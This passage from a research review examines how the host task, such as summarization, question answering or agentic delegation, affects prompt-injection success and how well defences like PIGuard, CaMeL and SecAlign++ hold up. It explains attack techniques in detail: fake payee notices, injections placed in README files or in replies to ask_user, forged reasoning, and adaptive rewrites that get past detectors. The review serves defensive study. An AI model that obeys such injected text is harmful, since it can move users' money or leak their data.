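| DataFilter (a model that rewrites the text) | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |

Delegation may help the attacker because the injection no longer has to look like an instruction. In one successful attack, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the injected text was a plausible billing notice that listed the attacker's account as the new payee. The notice contained no instructions, so PIGuard did not flag it. This attack resembles the false information in PIArena, except that it resulted in a payment rather than a wrong answer. The task was parameter-open, which suggests that an attacker does not need full control of the action if the text supplies the account number.

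The trend was weaker on other models. With PIGuard, GPT-5.4-mini's rates were 8.3%, 4.6% and 5.5% (2, 11 and 7 successful attacks). Fully specified tasks might also look less safe if the attacker knew more. When Ma and colleagues let the attacker optimize the attack for each user request, success on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard rose from 8.6% to 15.7% in Travel, the suite with most of the fully specified tasks.

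System-level defences, which limit what the agent may do, largely removed the pattern. Ma and colleagues tested three of them at each level:

- Progent derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request and updates it as the agent works.
- DRIFT plans the sequence of calls in advance and checks departures from the plan.
- ROPE traces where sensitive values came from, and blocks a call if, say, the account number came from untrusted text.

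On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was at most 11% at every level for the three main models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5. Rates were higher in some other tests. With Progent, the adaptive attack succeeded in 20.8% of action-open cases (5 of 24) on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and the standard attack succeeded in 19.3% of action-open cases on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDyn.

Without an attack, DRIFT reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude-Haiku-4.5. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points on the main models. However, the four action-open tasks make up only 7% of the AgentDojo set, so a defence could block all of them and still lower the share by no more than 7 points. Progent and DRIFT may be blocking all of them, because Ma and colleagues report that on many action-open tasks these defences permit only read-only tools.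 An agent limited in this way can't carry out the attacker's commands or much of the user's to-do list. CaMeL, which also controls where the values in a tool call may come from, was the most effective defence overall, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 26.3% of user tasks with it, compared with 66.7% with no defence.

### Agents that stop to ask

When a request leaves something out, an agent can ask the user instead of looking for the answer in the text. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether asking gives an attacker another way to attack the agent.

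Sehwag and colleagues built 728 pairs of user tasks and attacker's goals from all four AgentDojo suites, and removed one necessary detail from each user request. For example, "update my rent payment" became "update my payment". The agent could then call a tool named ask_user, and a second model wrote the user's reply. In the attacked version, the reply included both the missing detail and the attacker's request. They compared this with an ordinary injection in a tool result while the agent was working on the complete request.

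Most of the ten models were far more likely to obey the command when it appeared in the reply. The success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for o3, from 1.1% to 24.3% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5. Claude-Opus-4.7 stayed near zero. The gap remained among the requests on which all ten models had asked a question.

Those conditions differed both in whether the agent had stopped to ask a question and in how the injection reached it. To separate the two effects, Sehwag and colleagues also put the injection in an ordinary tool result after the agent had asked its question. Compared with the complete request, this raised the injection's success by only 2 to 5 points for the Gemini models, made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 or Claude-Opus-4.7, and lowered it for DeepSeek V3.2 and the two Qwen3 models. The agents' vulnerability therefore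 comes mostly from injections in the reply to their question, rather than from the request being incomplete.

It is debatable how much of this is a failure by the model. If a user answers a question and adds another request, a helpful agent should usually carry out that request. Sehwag and colleagues found that attacks in ordinary user messages succeeded more than 60% of the time even on models that resisted nearly all injections in tool results, which is roughly consistent with the instruction hierarchy. An answer that arrives through ask_user has the form of a tool result but appears to carry the user's authority.

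For the attack to work, the attacker must also be able to put text into the reply to the agent's question. The user might copy the answer from a document the attacker has altered, or the agent might ask in a shared channel where anyone can respond.

The wording of the injections probably also contributed to the gap. A model wrote the attacked replies as casual messages that fit the agent's question, while the ordinary injections followed AgentDojo's standard procedure. The attacker's goal was the same in both, but an agent may be more likely to follow a request that fits the conversation than one that interrupts it.

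Two light defences helped somewhat. On Gemini-3-Flash, a filter for suspicious text reduced the attack success rate in the reply from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting the available tools reduced it to 23.9%.

ASPI and AutoDojo test different kinds of incomplete requests. In AutoDojo, the user wants the agent to find the missing detail in text that a stranger may have written, while in ASPI the user supplies it. Asking the user should be safer if the reply really comes from the user, but neither experiment compares the two approaches on the same request.

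### Where the command sits

An agent may obey injected text in one file and ignore the same text in another, even when the user's task stays the same. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "trust region effect". Guo's team, which is not the one behind *IH-Challenge*, built 30 long tasks for agents that write code, use tools or handle office work, and placed identical injections in 36 locations. They counted only cases in which the agent had read the injection, which removes the problem of exposure in AutoDojo.

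For a coding agent running on GPT-5.4, the README file, which introduces a project to programmers, was the most effective location for three of the seven injected tasks:

| Location | List all files for later collection | Add a database query open to attack | Copy a protected system file |
|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% |
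| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% |

Averaged over all seven injected tasks, the agent was 2.6 times as likely to obey an injection in a README or TODO file as the same text in a code or data file. But it never deleted the protected system file, wherever in the project the instruction appeared. When Guo and colleagues put that instruction at the end of the user's own prompt, the agent deleted the file in 66% of cases.

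The effect of location may be another effect of delegation. Every coding task began by telling the agent to look over the project first, including "any setup, requirements, or documentation you come across". Programmers also expect to find instructions in README and TODO files, so the agent had some reason to treat instructions there as authoritative. Guo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without that opening, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between locations would remain without it.

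Which sources are riskiest also depends on the agent. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to injections in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was more vulnerable to those in shared documents and calendar entries. Position within a file had a smaller effect. On GPT-4o, injections succeeded in 51.2% of cases at the end of the surrounding text and 39.5% at the start. When Guo and colleagues changed the order in which a GPT-5.4 agent read four sources, the success rate hardly changed across 1,440 runs.

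They also found that GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable during short coding jobs. It obeyed 23.8% of the injections it read during single tasks, 12.2% when the job combined two or three tasks and 10.7% when it combined four or five. Perhaps a longer list of assigned work makes an unrelated request easier to overlook. In the tool-use tests, GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% of the attacks that failed and explicitly rejected the other 33.2%. But the jobs of different lengths also contained different files, so length may not be the cause.

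### Differences between tasks in INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest spread between agent tasks. The study gave 19 models a command line and 40 jobs, and planted 56 kinds of attack in files, settings, program output and archives. Over 26,220 undefended runs, the attacks' average success rate ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing job to 51.6% on a technical-writing job. It was 49.9% for organizing files, 47.9% for setting up software dependencies, and between 7% and 15% for most of the bug-fixing jobs.

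A security theme did not make agents reliably careful. One security job had a rate of 49.1% and another 8.5%.

This ranking may also reflect delegation, because setting up dependencies usually means following written directions, while fixing a bug means changing code until it works. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not label the jobs that way, and they present the associations with task properties as descriptive. Each attack ran only on jobs that had a suitable place for it, so the attacks differed between jobs. The number of models contributing to each job's average also varied, from 12 to 19. A job near the top of the list may therefore have been tested with easier attacks or weaker models.

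The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how runs are scored. Nguyen and colleagues scored each run twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge and once with a program that looked for traces of the attack. On one security job, the judge counted 36.5% of attacks as successful and the program counted 13.4%. Across all the jobs, the judge gave most models a higher attack success rate than the program did, but it gave GPT-5.4 a lower one, 12.6% against 19.6%. When three people labelled a sample of 219 runs, the judge missed 40% of those in which they agreed the agent had complied.

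INFUSE also suggests that system-level defences may not work as well elsewhere as they did in AutoDojo. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the ideas behind Progent and CaMeL to an agent that writes free-form shell commands, and neither version clearly reduced the attacks' success rate on any of five models. A list of permitted tools is a strong limit when one tool sends money and another reads the balance. Such a list is much harder to write for a command line, where the same program can do harmless or harmful things.

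### Are agents more susceptible than text tasks?

Comparing published success rates can give almost any answer, depending on which rates are chosen. INFUSE's rate averaged 19.6% over its 19 models, and BIPIA's rate for summarization averaged 19.7% over 25 mostly older models. These numbers come from different models, attacks and tests of success, so their similarity is not evidence that agents and summarizers are equally vulnerable.

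Even for a single model, whether agents look worse than text tasks depends on which results are compared. In the security-log experiment, GPT-4o-mini obeyed 21% of injections when labelling and 38% when summarizing. As an agent, it obeyed 33.8% in INFUSE and 58.6% in AutoDojo's undefended runs with the standard message. Agents look worse than summarizers by the AutoDojo figure but about the same by the INFUSE figure. One type of injection into the security logs succeeded in 96% of summaries, a higher rate than either agent figure.

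Gemini-3.1-Pro obeyed 1.1% of ordinary tool-result injections in ASPI but 19.3% in the tool-use tests by Guo and colleagues, although both studies tested agents on tasks adapted from AgentDojo. Guo and colleagues joined six to eight tasks together and left out runs in which the agent never read the injection. If choices like these can change a rate by a factor of 17, a similar gap between an agent benchmark and a summarization benchmark is weak evidence that the task itself matters.

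An agent also needs more skill to carry out the attacker's goal. A summarizer obeys by adding a sentence, while an agent may have to search for the most expensive hotel in Paris, find the user's passport number and send it to the right address. Tests count every unsuccessful attack as resistance, so weak agents can look safer than they are. In the tool-use tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o tried to do the attacker's task and failed in 18% of the unsuccessful attacks. The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of that drop would have occurred in any rerun, because they repeated only attacks that had already succeeded once.

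NTBench comes closer to a fair comparison because one team built near targets for both kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Sol followed incorrect near targets about equally often in language tasks and on AgentDojo, though success was measured differently in the two.

The division between agents and text tasks may also be the wrong one. One AgentDojo user asks the agent to summarize an article and send it to a colleague, which is both a text task and an agent task. The requests for travel recommendations, such as the best-rated restaurant or car rental company in a city, are question answering that takes several steps, and they make up most of the fully specified group, where attacks succeeded least. In the same benchmark, with the same models and the same kind of injection, attacks succeeded most when the task was to follow instructions in a web page or a letter. A developer would learn more about an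 agent's risk from asking what the text is allowed to decide than from knowing that it is an agent.

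## Why the task matters: explanations and tests of them

Tasks usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why a hidden command works on one and fails on another. In a typical summarization prompt, the instruction comes before the text and the answer runs to several sentences. In a typical question-answering prompt, the question comes after the text and the answer may be three words long. Five explanations are worth separating because they make different predictions:

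| What might matter | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Where the user's instruction stands | Moving the instruction changes the success rate, and tasks look more alike when they share a layout |
| How free the answer is | A task becomes safer when the answer must take a fixed form |
| How well the injected aim fits the answer | The riskiest task changes with what the attacker wants |
| How much authority the task gives the text | The same text has more influence when the user leaves more to it |
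| What the model learned in training | The riskiest task changes from model to model |

More than one of these may be true.

### Where the user's instruction stands

Yi and colleagues suggested that position explains the high attack success on summaries in BIPIA. In the other prompts, a question followed the text, but in summarization nothing did, so a command at the end of an article was the last instruction before the reply. They also found that commands worked better at the end of a text than at the beginning or in the middle. They suggested that most training examples put the instruction last, so models may have learned to give extra weight to whatever comes there.

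If this is right, a developer could protect a model by putting the user's instruction after the text. Hwang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 70B on the translation tasks in DIM-Bench, and the model did worse. The table shows the share of texts it translated correctly.

| Instruction | Code request | Maths problem | Reasoning question | Bias item | Story with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
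| Before the text | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| After the text | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

Code requests account for about 15 points of the 18-point fall in the average. Accuracy on maths problems also fell by more than chance would explain. The other three probably didn't change, because the 0.00 for stories looks unusually low for this model.

Performance may have dropped most on code requests because they are direct orders. When the translation instruction follows one, the prompt reads like two orders in a row, first to write a function and then to translate. The scoring may also have contributed. If a model added a solution to its translation, that counted as a failure for code requests and maths problems but not for reasoning questions, so moving the instruction may have caused some failures on reasoning questions that the scores don't include.

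Differences in the prompts help reconcile the two findings. Yi and colleagues write that the summarization prompt had no "additional" user instructions at the end, which suggests that their prompts also introduced the task at the start. Hwang and colleagues moved the only task instruction to the end, so the model read the whole text before being told what to do with it. The embedded commands differed too. In BIPIA they were short instructions planted in an email or article. In DIM-Bench a code request was the entire text, so moving the translation instruction left the request at the start of the prompt.

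### Position, role and label tested separately

In a much larger controlled study, *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that the start of a message can be a strong position for an instruction. They point out that a system prompt differs from other text in three ways at once: it comes first, it has the system role, and its label presents it as policy. When a model ignores a system prompt, any of the three could be the reason.

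To separate them, Laddha and colleagues built 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five conflicting instructions. In one scenario, each of five instructions gives a different way to capitalize the field names in a file. The tasks were to choose which tool to call first, where to write a file, what format to use, what order to run three steps in, or whether to refuse a restricted action. Seven experiments changed how the instructions reached the model but kept their wording fixed. The researchers ran 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They tested the 12 Qwen models with step-by-step thinking both off and on, and the two gpt-oss models with it on, for 26 configurations in total. Each configuration was given about 28,000 or 29,000 trials, most of them three times, and a program scored all 1,887,356 replies.

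The table gives the range across the configurations in each family, as a percentage of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions. The "operator" is whoever deploys the agent. Their instruction is in the system message, or in the developer message on gpt-oss.

| Result | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions wins, same message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
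| First of two instructions wins, separate messages | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
| Operator's instruction, sent first, beats a later one | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |

When a message contained two instructions, models usually followed the first, but much of this preference disappeared when the instructions were in separate messages. This fits the DIM-Bench result if the code request and the translation instruction shared a message, because the move made the code request the first instruction in it. It fits the BIPIA result less well, because hidden commands worked best at the end of a text, where they should have worked worst if being first were all that mattered.

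Another result from Laddha and colleagues helps explain BIPIA's results. Qwen 3 followed the later of two competing instructions 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both came before the task statement than when the task statement came first or between them. They suggest that the model may treat an instruction after the task as a correction to it. In BIPIA's summarization prompts, the hidden command came after the task, while in the question-answering prompts it came before the user's question.

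So both findings could be right. A request can look like the task when it opens a message and like a correction when it follows the task. If so, the safest layout would state the task both before and after the text. This explanation is tentative because nearly all the instructions in the controlled study were single lines that gave an agent conflicting next steps, not commands hidden in a text to be translated or summarized. When Laddha and colleagues surrounded the lines with realistic text, gpt-oss followed the operator's instruction 15 to 30 points less often, while Qwen followed it more often in some cases and less often in others.

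The position of the instruction clearly affects obedience, but large differences between tasks remain when the layout is the same. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that repeating the instruction after the text halved attack success on GPT-4 in hate detection but hardly changed it in summarization. The strongest prompt in *BASIS* also repeated the task after the text, yet translation remained far riskier than reading comprehension. In BIPIA, the question came last for both tables and emails, but GPT-4 obeyed hidden commands more than twice as often when answering questions about tables.

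Position and role can also produce differences that look like effects of the task. When the job was to call a tool or write a file, the operator's instruction prevailed less often in the system message than as the same labelled text in a user message. The drop was between 6 and 49 points and appeared in all 26 configurations. When the job was to produce a particular format, it appeared in none. This could mean that models respect the system message for formatting but not for actions, or it could be an effect of where the tools are listed. All three families' chat formats list the available tools in the system or developer message, so the operator's instruction was next to those definitions in the tool and file tasks, while the format tasks offered no such tools. Laddha and colleagues note that they cannot separate these two explanations. Other comparisons of host tasks can have the same problem,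 since a new task often changes the prompt in ways unrelated to what the user wants.

### The form of the answer and the attacker's aim

One explanation is that some tasks limit what the model can write. A model that can reply only "spam" or "not spam" cannot write an advertisement, even if a hidden command calls for one. The best test of this explanation is the experiment on security logs, which restricted every task to fixed forms of answer. For one type of injection, this narrowed the gap in obedience between summary and labeling tasks, though fairer scoring may explain some of the change.

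A fixed answer format also protects only against attacks that need free text. A spammer only needs a spam filter to give the wrong label, which a one-word answer can do. The risk of an answer format therefore depends on what the attacker wants, as the fit explanation predicts. NTBench directly supports this prediction, since the ranking of short summaries and questions on retrieved passages reversed on four models when the attacker's aim changed from incorrect output to harmful output.

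These two explanations are hard to distinguish. A hidden command could aim to make a summary omit a fact, give a false total or include a link, but fewer such aims are possible with a label. An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the aim fixed, such as producing a false total, and asking the model for the total once as a single number and once within a paragraph.

### What a model registers before it answers

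The task could affect obedience by changing whether the model registers a hidden command as a request, or by changing how it responds to a request it has registered. Outputs alone cannot distinguish these two possibilities, so researchers have looked at the model's internal activity.

Ye and colleagues' probes revealed a failure they call role confusion, in which a model identifies who is speaking more from wording than from role labels. In a larger test, they relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. A web page containing a command in a user's voice would reach the model under the same label. Across four open models, the messages still registered as user text at 76% to 88%, and as tool output at no more than 20%.

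The text around a command also matters. In their attacks on agents, Ye and colleagues put one fixed command inside 212 different framings and measured how strongly the command itself registered as user text. Framings that claimed the text came from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% on this measure. Similarly, the further into a system prompt a token was, the less it registered as system text, and adding system tags made no difference. Position may therefore affect obedience partly by changing whose words the model takes a command to be.

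These readings only correlate with obedience in the agent attacks, but another experiment by the same researchers comes closer to showing a cause. The injected text imitated the model's own reasoning and argued for complying with a harmful request. Removing the model's characteristic style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

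These experiments don't show why one host task is riskier than another, because every agent had the same task, summarizing a web page. Running the same probes on one command under several host tasks would help explain the difference. If the model represented the command as user text equally strongly under every task but obeyed it more often under some, the task would have to affect a later stage of processing.

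Some older work on activations varied the task a little. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model has taken on a task the user did not set, which they call task drift. They recorded the model's activations at the last token after it had read the user's request, and again after it had also read the text, then subtracted the first from the second. A simple classifier trained on these differences could distinguish texts with an injected task from clean ones. On each of six models, all now out of date, it gave a random injected text a higher score than a random clean one at least 99% of the time.

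The only host tasks compared in that work were answering a question and answering a question plus doing a second job, such as summarizing the text. Injected texts produced a weaker signal when Mistral 7B had two jobs, but the other models showed little difference, and clean and injected texts could still be told apart.

Detection was still nearly perfect on the small Phi-3 3.8B when the two tasks fit closely, whether the injected task was another question about the same paragraph or both tasks were translations. (The published scores for those two tests are identical at all five layers, so one set may be a copying error.) So if injections that fit the task succeed more often, the reason may not be that the model fails to register them. But these injections were openly phrased as requests and did not ask for a wrong answer, so they were much less subtle than NTBench's near targets.

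The most useful result for comparing tasks comes from an experiment without any attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B summarize 1,000 real chatbot conversations, which naturally contain many requests, and measured how far the text moved the model from the original task. For comparison, the average distance was 0.55 for ordinary clean texts and 1.57 for texts with an injected task.

| What the prompt said about the conversation | Average distance |
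|---|---|
| Only that it was a conversation | 1.15 |
| Where it began and ended, and not to follow further instructions | 1.03 |
| The same, with more emphasis on ignoring its instructions | 0.54 |

The conversations were the same each time, so the signal depended on how the prompt described the task. With the weakest description, the detector responded to harmless requests in a chat log much as it does to an attack, and with the strongest, much as it does to ordinary prose.

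Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the distance reflects which instructions a model is likely to carry out. But they also found that distances were about the same whether or not the model had carried out the injected task, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. The distance seems to show that a model has registered a request, not that it will obey. Much of the difference in obedience between tasks could then arise later, when the model generates its reply. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the activations capture.

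### How much authority the task gives the text

In the agent experiments, attacks generally succeeded less often when the user specified everything than when the user left something for the text to specify. Part of this difference may be unavoidable, because no rule that considers only the text can be right for every task.

The supplier's email shows why. The right way to handle its line about forwarding the invoice depends on the user's request. Across the five requests, it ranges from translating the line into French to perhaps forwarding the invoice, although the email stays the same. A rule that depends only on the email has to give the same result all five times, so it must be wrong for some of the requests.

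The rule "never carry out a command found in the text" depends only on the text, and it goes wrong only when the task delegates something, as "Deal with this email" does. A cautious developer could avoid that problem by not offering such tasks. But the rule is incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether the model should translate the command, report it, weigh it or leave it out. Deleting every command before the model reads the text is a complete rule, but it fails even on tasks that delegate nothing, such as translation.

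Wallace and colleagues adopted something close to the ban when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the instruction hierarchy. Their rule for closed tasks was to ignore every embedded instruction, and for the time being they also applied it to anything the model read while browsing or using tools. Yet their examples of instructions a model *should* follow include "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score" on a web page. The rule and the example are compatible if the model clicks because the user asked for the score, and treats the words on the page only as information about where to find it.

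The instruction hierarchy can accommodate the email example in the same way, because third-party text can affect which response satisfies the user's request without replacing that request. If the user asks for a French translation, the email determines what the translation should say. If the user says "Deal with this email", it helps determine which action the user has asked for. On this reading, the hierarchy already takes both the task and the text into account, so the argument does not count against it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explicitly includes the task in the rule by letting the user or developer delegate authority to text that otherwise has none.

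The distinction between informing and overriding does not settle every case. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about eligibility for a tax credit and gives an income and a social security number. The model finds a web page that recommends checking eligibility at a URL that contains both. The suggestion is relevant and contradicts nothing the user said, so it could pass as information. But following it would send private data to a stranger, and OpenAI counts this as violating a separate principle, that the model should limit side effects. For longer jobs, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree on which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask.

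Sometimes the model also needs the task to work out whose words it is reading. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity, without quotation marks, and asks for an email summarizing it. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward any matches. The line is plain text in the user's own message, so by role alone it has the user's authority. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary and ask whether the user really meant the rest. The line is suspicious largely because it doesn't fit the task.

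Even in a closed task, the user may want some instructions in the text to be followed. Suppose a manual to be translated includes a note asking translators to leave product names in English. A human translator would probably follow the note, or at least ask about it, and the client would be glad. A model trained to treat every embedded instruction as data would translate the note and might translate the product names too. Such cases are probably rare enough that ignoring all embedded instructions is still the better default for closed tasks, but they suggest that how much authority these instructions have varies among text tasks, as well as between text tasks and agents.

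### What the model learned in training

Wallace and colleagues prepared their training data differently for different tasks, so their method could make some tasks safer than others. Only the examples for open-ended assistants included lower-ranking instructions that the model should follow. For each closed task, a language model wrote injections, and another model did the task with an extra system message that told it to treat any instructions as data. They discarded the cases where the injection still worked, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the remaining answers without the extra message. In one test, the original model obeyed an order to output a function call instead of translating the text into Spanish, while the trained model translated the order.

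The training also helped in situations it had not covered, such as injections in results from tools other than a browser. That counts against a narrow version of the training explanation, in which a model resists injections only on the tasks it practised. But Wallace and colleagues gave a single score for all closed tasks, so their results do not show whether the protection varied from task to task.

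The controlled study of position gives some support to a broader version. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and it was the only family that usually followed the operator's instruction over a later one. Part of this lead depends on which replies are counted. Among all valid replies, including those that took no action, the larger gpt-oss model followed the operator's instruction 51% of the time, compared with about 30% for a Qwen 3.5 model of similar size, but the smaller gpt-oss model did so only 35% of the time. The families also use different chat formats, so training is a likely cause but not the only possible one.

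Whether a model resists a hidden command may depend less on its task than on which attacks it has learned to recognize. Ye and colleagues distinguish models that recognize where text came from, which should protect them against new attacks, from models that have memorized what attacks look like. In their experiments on agents, five of six models obeyed an ordinary injected command only 0% to 2% of the time. When the same command came with forged reasoning, all six obeyed it 56% to 70% of the time. The host task was the same in both conditions, so the five models' resistance to the ordinary command seems to have come largely from recognizing a familiar kind of attack. If so, a task can look safe mainly because researchers tested it with attacks the model had already learned to resist.

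In NTBench, summarizing several news articles was the safest of ten tasks for Claude Opus 5 and the riskiest for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Training is still the most natural explanation for this difference, which the other four explanations cannot account for on their own. Both models had the same documents, injected aims and user requests, so the form of the answer, the fit of the injection and the authority of the text were the same for both. Those features may still matter, but their effect must depend on the model's training or on some other difference between the models, such as size.

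## Whether a defence built for one task works on another

Whether a defence carries over to a new task depends on what one measures. Static security carries over if the defence still stops a fixed injected text on the new task. Adaptive security carries over if the defence still stops an attacker who keeps rewriting the text. Utility carries over if the model can do the new task with the defence in place.

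A defence can work against one attack and fail against another. Meta-SecAlign, which trains models to resist injected commands, cut the success rate of a standard attack on agents to a few per cent, although its training data contained no agent tasks. Attackers who could adapt still succeeded in 94% of text cases and 79% of agent cases.

### Eight defences on the same text tasks

Geng and colleagues ran eight defences on all 13 of PIArena's text datasets. PISanitizer, DataFilter and PromptArmor try to remove injected text before the model reads it. SecAlign++ is the training method behind Meta-SecAlign. The other four, DataSentinel, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Attention Tracker, are detectors. If a detector flags the text, the application returns a fixed refusal.

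The table shows the success rate of the plain attack, the one with no added persuasion, on five of the datasets.

| Defence | Short questions (SQuAD v2) | Short summaries (Dolly) | Long questions (HotpotQA) | Report summaries (GovReport) | News summaries (Multi-News) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| PISanitizer | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| SecAlign++ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
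| DataFilter | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| PromptArmor | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| DataSentinel | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| PromptGuard | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| PIGuard | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Without a defence, the attack works about equally often on SQuAD questions and on summaries of government reports, so the differences between the two tasks when a defence is used come from the defence. With PIGuard, the attack succeeds 15% of the time on the questions and 80% of the time on the summaries. With PromptGuard, the rates are 24% and 85%.

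These two detectors classify the text alone and have no information about the host task, so their better results on question answering than on summarization must come from the documents and the injections in them. Length is the most likely cause. On five of the six long datasets, PromptGuard left the attack success rate within 2 percentage points of the undefended rate, whether the task was to answer questions, find a passage, complete code or summarize. On short texts from the Dolly dataset, PIGuard let through 27% of attacks on question answering and 35% of those on summarization, a gap small enough to be chance.

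How much harm the failure does still depends on the host task. With PromptGuard, the attack succeeded on 13% of the long HotpotQA questions and 85% of the report summaries, nearly the same rates as with no defence. Checking long documents one sentence at a time, as Ma and colleagues did with PIGuard in AutoDojo, might help against fixed attacks.

DataSentinel has the opposite problem on long documents and flags clean ones. With no attack present, it reduced the score on long HotpotQA questions from 0.54 to 0.13 and on finding a passage from 1.00 to 0.08. If a refusal scores zero, it must have blocked roughly three quarters of the clean documents in the first case and over 90% in the second. Its low attack success rates on those datasets are therefore weak evidence that it can tell attacks from clean text. On short texts, it blocked almost no clean ones but let through about half of the plain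 attacks.

DataFilter, which rewrites the text, also hurts performance on some tasks and not others. It lowered scores by at most 2 points on the short texts, but cut the score for finding a passage from 1.00 to 0.34 and for code completion from 0.61 to 0.21. A rewritten document may keep enough of its meaning for a summary while losing the exact wording that other tasks need.

DataFilter's results also suggest that it relies on injections looking like attacks. On SQuAD with no defence, the combined attack, with its order to ignore earlier instructions, succeeded more often than the plain one, by 97% to 86%. With DataFilter, the combined attack succeeded in 24% of cases and the plain one in 74%. The added persuasion apparently made the injection much easier to filter out. Averaged over all 13 datasets, the rates were 22% and 37%. (The paper's text gives 52% and 51%, but those are DataFilter's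 utility scores.)

Success on older benchmarks predicted these results poorly. On SEP, the benchmark of stray questions, DataFilter reduced attack success from 72% to 1%. PIGuard reduced it to zero on SEP and on the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built in 2023. A developer who had tested only on those two would have expected PIGuard to protect report summaries too.

### Text tasks under adaptive attack

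PISanitizer seems to work well across text tasks as long as the attack is fixed. The combined attack succeeded against it 4% of the time on average and the plain attack 11%, and the defence did not reduce average utility. Under Geng and colleagues' adaptive attack, the success rate rose to 86%, compared with 92% against both PromptArmor and PromptGuard.

SecAlign++ did much better, with 21% of attacks succeeding. The success rate was 35% to 44% on the three summarization datasets, but only 2% to 30% on the seven question-answering ones. This difference between tasks could not be seen when nearly every adaptive attack succeeded.

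Some of that gap is probably due to the documents, since the rates for questions and summaries in Dolly differ by only 5 points. The gap is larger on long documents, where the rates were 2% and 24% for questions and 42% and 44% for summaries. Undefended models showed the same pattern under the plain attack, so SecAlign++ seems to reduce the risk on both kinds of task without removing the difference between them.

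### What BASIS measures on four tasks

The probe that Qin and colleagues used to score prompts, which predicts whether a model will obey an injection, is also half of a defence. For each attention head, its input is the ratio

ρ = *S*ᵢ / (*S*ᵢ + *S*ₓ),

where *S*ᵢ is the attention that the last input token gives to the instruction and *S*ₓ the attention it gives to the text. A second probe uses the same ratios to estimate whether the text contains an injection at all. BASIS refuses a request only if both estimates are high, because refusing every text that contains an attack also blocks many that the model would have handled correctly.

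Qin and colleagues report separate results for sentiment, translation, summarization and reading comprehension. For each task, they trained probes on some examples and tested them on others from the same task. The results show that the method works on all four tasks if it is retrained for each one, but they don't show that a defence trained on one task transfers to another.

Even then, the defence worked better on some tasks than on others. Averaged over six models, it caught 91% to 95% of the successful attacks on each task. But of the attacked texts that the model would have handled correctly, it also refused 9% in sentiment classification and 31% in translation.

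Qin and colleagues did test transfer between six types of attack. A probe trained to detect one type perfectly separated the other five from clean text. A similar test across tasks would be simple to run. For a developer with one fixed task, retraining may be easy enough that transfer is unimportant, since both probes were already accurate on sentiment classification with 100 training examples. Transfer matters more for a general assistant, whose developer can't collect examples of every task in advance.

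The ready-made detectors in the same experiment do give evidence about transfer, because Qin and colleagues did not retrain them for each task:

| Detector and error | Sentiment | Translation | Summarization | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, clean texts flagged | 92% | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| PromptGuard, injections missed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI, clean texts flagged | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
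| ProtectAI, injections missed | 8% | 24% | 66% | 51% |

PromptGuard would be almost unusable for classifying sentiment but fairly good for reading comprehension. ProtectAI works well on sentiment but misses most injections in the summarization texts. Qin and colleagues suggest that injections are harder for ProtectAI to detect in longer texts. As in PIArena, the detectors receive only the text, so a detector that works on one task should also work on another with similar documents, but it may not work on the same task if the documents differ.

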